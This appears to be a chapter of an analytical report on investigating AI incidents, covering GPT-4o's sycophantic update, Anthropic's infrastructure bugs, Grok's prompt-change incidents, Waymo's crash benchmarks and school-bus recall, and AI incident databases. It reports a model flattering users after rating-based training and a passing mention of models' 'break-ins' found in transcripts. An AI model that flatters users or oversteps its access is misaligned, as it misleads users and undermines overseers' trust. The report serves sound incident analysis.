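Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, it compared the new version with the old one in an A/B test. In such a test, a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, so both groups use the service during the same weeks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the users in the test seemed to like the update. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering chatbot can do well on all of these. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal, which probably made the problem worse.

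The company's other tests looked good too, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, its term for this eagerness to please. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company didn't publish how often either version gave sycophantic replies. An investigator could therefore use the dates to work out which version had answered a particular user, but not how typical the answer was of that version. OpenAI had expected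 the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so outsiders could easily have missed the change.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began giving some users worse answers, although the company hadn't meant to change the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run them. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

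The other two bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could make the software discard the most probable next token, and its effects varied with factors such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to match them with recent infrastructure changes and didn't immediately make the connection. Its tests had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

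Because of the routing bug, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. On Google Cloud, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Reruns on unaffected machines would probably have looked normal, as with OpenAI's hardware bug in 2024. A change log therefore has to cover servers and routing as well as the model and its instructions.

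### The same problem in 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, with a different set of causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
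- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text short. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

These changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug harder to find, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

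Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Trying many lines on many tests is likely to produce some drops by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of either it tried. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, and removing the instruction had little downside. Nobody was injured, but the same kind of error in a health chatbot could make it forget a prescription halfway through a conversation.

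### "An unauthorised modification"

xAI blamed Grok's replies about an alleged white genocide on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt on X. Someone had made the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, according to the statement that Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces. Users posted examples of the replies, and journalists at CNBC got similar ones themselves. xAI's usual checks hadn't stopped the edit because whoever made it had bypassed the review process.

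The explanation that one person's edit triggered the incident may well be accurate, and it fits the sudden start. But the edit could reach the public only because xAI's controls allowed someone to change the prompt without a review, and reversing the edit did not fix that weakness. xAI had a warning in February, when Grok briefly censored sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that, too, on an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

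After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public copies of its prompts. Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a 7 July update to code that fed into the chatbot. The update had let an outdated instruction into the prompt. The company called this an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

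The July trigger was new, and nobody appears to have called it unauthorised. But it was the third time in about five months that a change to Grok's instructions had reached the public before anyone stopped it. Checks on people who edit the prompt may not catch an instruction that arrives through other code. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again over racist posts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Those posts were replies to users' prompts and may have had a different cause.

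A weakness can also exist long before anything triggers it. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs was in a shortcut for choosing the next token, and a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it without anyone realising. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault, and the bug began to affect answers. Restoring the old code would have stopped the bad answers but left the bug in place. McAllister reports that Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

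An investigator who hears that an incident came from a one-time change should therefore ask for two more records. One is a list of every change in the past year that skipped review or that the company had to reverse. The other is the result of a trial in which someone submits a harmless but forbidden edit and sees whether it reaches a test version of the chatbot.

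## Should the comparison be with other systems or with people?

Comparing a medical chatbot with its earlier version can show that it got worse, but not whether patients would be safer without it. After an incident, people easily confuse whether the harmful output was typical of the system with whether the system does worse than an alternative. The first question depends on the system's own rate of harmful outputs, while the second also requires the alternative's rate.

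The two answers are independent. The table gives four invented sets of error rates for questions about changing a dose.

| | Pharmacists make the error less often | Pharmacists make it more often |
|---|---|---|
| The error is common for the chatbot | Chatbot 1 in 100, pharmacists 1 in 1,000 | Chatbot 1 in 100, pharmacists 1 in 50 |
| The error is rare for the chatbot | Chatbot 1 in 100,000, pharmacists 1 in a million | Chatbot 1 in 100,000, pharmacists 1 in 1,000 |

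In the top right cell, dangerous answers are ordinary behaviour for the chatbot, but sending every patient to a pharmacist instead would cause more harm. In the bottom left, the company can truthfully call the answer rare, but patients would be better off with a pharmacist.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between the chatbot and a telephone line staffed by pharmacists should compare those two. For a patient with a question at two in the morning, the only alternatives to the chatbot may be a search engine or a guess.

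### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The comparison with people is best developed for driverless cars, because companies can count the miles the cars drive and the police have long recorded human crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

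| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges are Poisson estimates from Waymo's rounded figures, which imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 183 with any injury and 80 with an airbag deployment. Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, there was a 15% chance of seeing none.

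Crash rates vary by place. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 4 would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice as dangerous as those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore takes its human figures from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and excludes freeways.

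It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose people crash five times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown (invented figures). Their average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If a robotaxi does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A robotaxi that crashed three times per million miles would look worse than people if compared with 1.8, even though it crashed less often than people would with the same mix of driving.

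The comparison also has to use the same definition of a crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless car companies have had to report very minor contact, while people often don't call the police about a dented bumper. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which police records capture more reliably, and counts them regardless of fault.

A comparison with human drivers can also mislead if it uses the wrong unit. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the second figure is the fair benchmark. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the first.

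Finally, people don't report every injury. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the reported rate by 0.68 corrects for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. So the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact correction, although reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

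The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. In the newer figures, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The advantage in a particular situation can therefore be much smaller than the average advantage.

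The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that people would normally report to the police. That result comes from 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than people in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. They had 4% more in Austin, but the sample was small.

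### What the US crash-reporting order collects

Both analyses take Waymo's crashes from reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, mainly so that NHTSA can find defects and enforce recalls. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged that only 22% were likely to be serious enough for a person to report. For example, it included every crash with an airbag deployment but usually excluded one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

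The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, or whether a human driver was present. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but other companies don't. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, and some of those crashes happened with a human supervisor present. Nobody can therefore use these counts to rank the three companies by safety.

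The order covers only crashes, so if a driverless car passes a school bus while children are crossing the road but hits nothing, its operator doesn't have to report it.

### Objections to the human benchmark

One objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The vehicle safety specialist Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that in any specific situation a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. In separate research on avoiding collisions, it does compare its cars with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

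The average driver seems the right comparison for predicting how injuries will change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. But Koopman's standard fits better for judging whether one car drove acceptably on a given day, since people don't excuse a dangerous manoeuvre just because drunk drivers do worse.

Some differences remain even after the matching. Human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its cars may also be newer than average, so better brakes and other safety features could account for part of the reduction in crashes. These problems probably can't explain a reduction of about 80%, but they make the exact percentage doubtful.

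Koopman's other objection is more damaging. Waymo's cars drove most of their miles on older versions of the software, and a new version can lose an ability that an old one had. A long record of few injuries is also weak evidence about how the cars behave in one uncommon situation.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta was filmed driving around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo said the bus had blocked a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible.

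NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened its inquiry on 17 October, lists one incident. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA inferred from this mileage and its discussions with the company that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

After the Atlanta case, the Austin Independent School District in Texas reviewed footage from the cameras it had fitted to all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had recorded repeated violations by Waymo vehicles.

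Austin ISD had counted 12 violations by Waymo cars by 29 October and 19 by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district complained that five had occurred after the company wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, and Waymo declined.

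These counts changed the federal inquiry. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited the 19 incidents and asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the school bus fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September and changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo replaced the software between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

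The recall report also mentions that in October Waymo's engineers were already analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. So the company had some measure of how often this happened, but the public learned about the pattern from a school district's cameras.

The wrong prediction may not have been the only fault. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or slow down before passing the bus. NewsNation describes other footage in which a car passes the first stop arm and then halts abruptly beside the bus.

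### After the fix

The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If school was open for six of the weeks since the fix, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about nine more violations, but the cameras recorded five. That suggests an improvement, but even at the old rate there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer.

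At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

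The NTSB opened another investigation after an incident on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the identified incidents took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

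The fix may have made a difference even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 12 incidents in eight school weeks before the fix and 18 in 30 school weeks after it (invented figures). Sixty percent would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen from 1.5 to 0.6. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't eliminate the behaviour. NHTSA's public summary could have settled more, but it marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

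### How many buses did the cars encounter?

Austin's cameras record any vehicle that passes a bus illegally, so they detect violations by human drivers and robotaxis in the same way. From August to late November 2025, the district mailed more than 6,700 citations. Waymo had only 19 violations, but it also had a tiny share of the cars.

Koopman tried to allow for this by comparing rates. Waymo had 24 violations with a fleet of roughly 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. Human drivers had about 7,000 violations in an area with roughly 700,000 residents, or one per 100 residents. Waymo's rate is twelve times higher, but a robotaxi may be on the road all day while most private cars are parked. If each robotaxi met twelve times as many stopped buses as the average resident did, Waymo and human drivers would have the same rate of violations per stopped bus.

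Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of people who received a citation did not get a second one that semester as evidence that human drivers learn from their tickets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, few ticketed drivers would get a second even if nobody learned anything.

The missing denominator is the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered. NHTSA asked for this count, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). As of early December 2026, no such count appears to be public. The nearest substitute is a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Education Week (2026), that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Dividing Austin's violations by that number would mix one city's incidents with a national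 total. An "encounter" may also include buses that were moving or had no signals on.

The evidence therefore shows that the Atlanta incident was not a one-off, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more often than people do in the same situation. Waymo responded to the criticism partly by saying that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but that comparison doesn't measure how often either of them passes stopped buses.

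### When is it fair to compare AI models?

The rules for matching robotaxis with human drivers apply equally well to chatbots. Suppose the invented company's chatbot gives dangerous answers to 0.5% of questions about doses, more than four times its rival's rate of 0.11%. Suppose also that both chatbots fail on 1% of questions from people taking several medicines and 0.01% of the rest, but that these harder questions make up half of the company's total and only a tenth of the rival's. The chatbots are then equally safe, and their overall rates differ only because their users do. The investigator can correct for this by weighting both chatbots' rates by the same mix of questions, as Waymo does with neighbourhoods.

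Whether to give both models the same tools depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing a product should test each one as sold, including its search software and safety filters. An investigator who wants to know whether the model itself caused the failure should give both models the same leaflets and instructions.

Detection effort also has to match. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and a company that never searched would have had none to report. If two companies' chatbots each give 100 dangerous answers a month, and one company finds 90 while the other finds ten, the more careful company's chatbot will appear nine times worse. Investigators who rebuild incidents avoid this problem by checking every model in the same way. The five models' harm rates in the earlier experiments are therefore a fair comparison for the hazards tested, but not for a mixture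 of ordinary tasks.

Putting the patient's question to a rival chatbot is a biased test. The question came to light because the first chatbot failed on it, so if both chatbots fail on 1% of questions, but on different ones, the rival will almost always do better on this one. Asking a pharmacist that one question has the same flaw. In a fairer test, investigators draw questions at random from both companies' logs, put each one to both chatbots, and have pharmacists judge the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They should use only the opening question of each conversation, because later messages from the user respond to what the original chatbot said.

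## What can public incident databases show?

The invented health company might defend its chatbot by pointing out that a public database of AI incidents lists no other case of the chatbot doubling somebody's dose. Anyone can check this in a few minutes without access to the company's logs. How much the lack of other listed cases proves depends on how cases get into the database and how its editors count them.

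### How a case becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide how to handle each one. In October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 documents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is one source document, from an incident, which is the editors' record of one event. If a second newspaper covers the event, or a victim sues six months later, the editors normally add another report to the same incident. To qualify as an incident, a case needs a specific event, harm or near harm, an AI system that helped to cause the event, and at least one adequate source.

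These rules leave out much of what an investigator would count. A wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually not an incident. The invented chatbot gives 250 dangerous answers a month. The patient who went to hospital could become an entry, and so could a user whose pharmacist caught the mistake, if somebody published the story, but a user who ignored the advice would not. If the company released a study that found the 250 dangerous answers but described no individual case, the editors would normally file it as an "issue", meaning a hazard without an event, and the count of incidents would omit the best evidence of frequency.

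The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD uses language models to sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. They process about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives the daily number of incidents and hazards identified as around 10 in one part of its description and around 30 in another.

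Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit over the overdose could therefore count as another report of the same incident in one database and as a new incident in the other.

Duplicates can dominate search results. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories that described no particular person.

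### Why repeated failures are hard to count

An AI system can make the same mistake thousands of times. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a facial recognition system at a checkpoint. If people reported every misidentification and each report needed its own entry, the database's editors would soon be overwhelmed. The paper's solution is the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors give a variant a number under the original incident, which takes less work than writing a new entry.

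The current rules let editors create a new incident instead of a variant if merging two events would hide a different place, victim or official response. If nobody knows which AI system was involved in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking them as related incidents. If forty users received the same wrong dose, the database could therefore record one incident with 39 variants or several incidents. Most likely, it would include only one or two of the forty cases, because no newspaper would have reported the others.

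Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call this problem "multiplicity". Public reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another. One entry covers a federal inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Another might cover a single car that braked for no reason, but a count of entries treats the two as equal.

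In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the growth in incidents "vertical". The database then held slightly more than 400 incidents. By October 2025 it held 1,200, an average increase of about 24 a month. The database grew steadily, but ChatGPT use grew faster, from about 140 million weekly users to 850 million in 2024 and 2025 alone. The number of entries partly depends on how much the editors can process.

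### What a rising count mixes together

Like the number of reports a company receives, the number of entries depends on use, harm per use and the share of harms recorded. Changes in the three multiply:

**growth in entries = growth in use × change in harm per use × change in the share recorded**

Very different histories can therefore double the count (these figures are invented):

| Use | Harm per use | Share of harms recorded | Entries |
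|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Doubles | Unchanged | Double |
| Grows fourfold | Halves | Unchanged | Double |
| Grows tenfold | Unchanged | Falls by 80% | Double |

In the first row, the systems have become more dangerous, and investigators urgently need to find out why. In the second, the systems have become safer. In the third, their safety hasn't changed, but the press has lost interest.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares growth in incidents with growth in AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to leading AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by about 91%. A broader comparison, which combined several measures of incidents and of use, showed a fall of about 80%.

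Those falls are consistent with AI becoming safer per use, which is how Trout and colleagues cautiously interpret them, though they also suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported. If harm per dollar had stayed the same, the share of harms recorded in the database would have had to fall by 91%, for example from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,150. That is a large fall, but the kind of chatbot error that made the news in 2023 rarely does now. The incident and spending figures also cover different things, because the database includes car crashes and deepfakes that have little to do with what businesses spend on language models.

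A different pair of measures gives a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, a count based on OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by about 12%. This count may be biased in the opposite direction, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations.

Counts by category can also be unreliable because experts may classify the same incident differently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement beyond chance on the severity of the harm was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. The sample was small, but a chart of "severe" incidents could look quite different if someone else had classified them.

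A theme's share of coverage does not show whether incidents of that kind became more or less common. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share over time. If stories about privacy fall from 200 a year to 150 while all other stories fall from 800 to 350, privacy's share rises from 20% to 30%. The number of stories may have fallen because fewer people were harmed or because journalists moved on to other subjects.

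Readers easily forget these limits. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran a headline saying a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. In an essay for the project, its founder lists this coverage among its achievements and calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Atherton and McGregor are more careful in the editors' guide, where they warn against using the database's counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses.

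### A test against California's collision records

Most counts of AI incidents can't be checked, because nobody has the true number. Driverless cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks what happens on the road.

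They compared the database's monthly count of incidents involving autonomous vehicles with the state's monthly count of collisions. They describe the period as 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, and the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

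Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the database could at least identify the right stage of a problem. They defined six phases, including rare occurrence, rapid expansion and a persistent but controlled level of harm, and used the level and trend of each series to assign every month to a phase. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

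kappa = (15.3% − 9.7%) ÷ (100% − 9.7%) = 0.062.

That is about the level of agreement expected by chance. The database also missed three of the five dates when the state's record shifted to a new level.

The test is somewhat harsher than it looks. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that never occurred in the state's record, so the two could agree in at most 46% of months. The database also appears to include cars outside California and Teslas supervised by a human, which the state's collision records would not cover.

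Small counts also weaken a correlation, even when a database records collisions without bias. In an invented example, a state averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and a database records a random 6% of them. The correlation between recorded and actual monthly counts would be only about 0.37. The measured value of 0.123 is lower, but with so few months of data, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.3. The test therefore shows that monthly counts from the database are a very poor guide to collisions in California, but not how much of that is due to journalists' choices and how much to sparse data.

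Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles fell, and they took this as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had never changed, a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time. The calculation also uses the media-based count that failed the test above. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same miles would have been much more informative.

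Reading the entries worked better than counting them. By reading them, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Two of those dates bracket the period of greatest risk in the state's records. The researchers already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test of what a reader could discover from the entries.

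They applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official record exists. They used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, given to eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub as a rough measure of exposure. After adjustment for this and for public attention, the number of incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the next 43 months. The result held when they varied the settings of the analysis, which makes it less likely that an arbitrary choice produced it. But varying the settings cannot show whether deepfakes caused more harm or people became more willing to report it.

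### Estimating a trend or declining to

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use incident databases without treating their counts as rates. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. For the invented chatbot, the question could be "Among conversations with this chatbot in which a user asks about changing a dose, how many contain dangerous advice per month?" Writing the question first makes the analyst choose a denominator before seeing which choice gives the more striking result.

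The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The evidence falls into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with mandatory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statements.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

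An incident database usually gives only a minimum estimate of harm, since the true harm can't be less than what people have recorded. Confidence in the final answer can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure shows whether harm per use is rising or falling. The combination gives one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
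|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues put cyberattacks and deepfake scams in this category, partly because attackers don't disclose failed attempts. They treat declining to classify as a finding in its own right, and a regulator can use it to decide which data to demand.

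The method uses trends because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If a database records one harm in 1,000 in each of two years, both counts are far too low, but the ratio between them is right. The ratio becomes misleading if reporting habits change, as they are likely to after a well-publicised death or lawsuit.

### Twelve entries and up to 110,025 harms

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues consider American users who turn to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

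A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two fully matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts with no single victim. Almost all the estimated harms came from two of the general accounts, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

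Between the two years, the number of entries rose sixfold and the number of harms they represented rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. The second figure is so high largely because OpenAI published a statement in 2025 but no such statement in 2024, and the statement counted users at risk, not harmful replies.

Mengesha and colleagues used other sources for their estimate. They took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have suicidal conversations and applied it to all American chatbot users. They put the number of those users at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Based on OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that 60% of replies in suicidal conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

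| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesirable reply | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

They classify the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence, because harm per conversation fell while exposure rose. Their simulation, which allowed for errors in the estimates, gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". The word "mitigating" could mislead on its own, since by the same estimates there were 1.6 million more conversations with an undesirable reply in 2025 than in 2024.

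The improvement per conversation comes entirely from the three assumed percentages. OpenAI measured its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably much too high for ordinary use. The direction of the change may still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally throughout. The assumption that every other company's chatbot improved on the same dates as ChatGPT is harder to justify. The 12 database entries made little difference to the result, because even the upper figure of 110,025 is under 3% of the 4 million.

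### Comparing shares of reports

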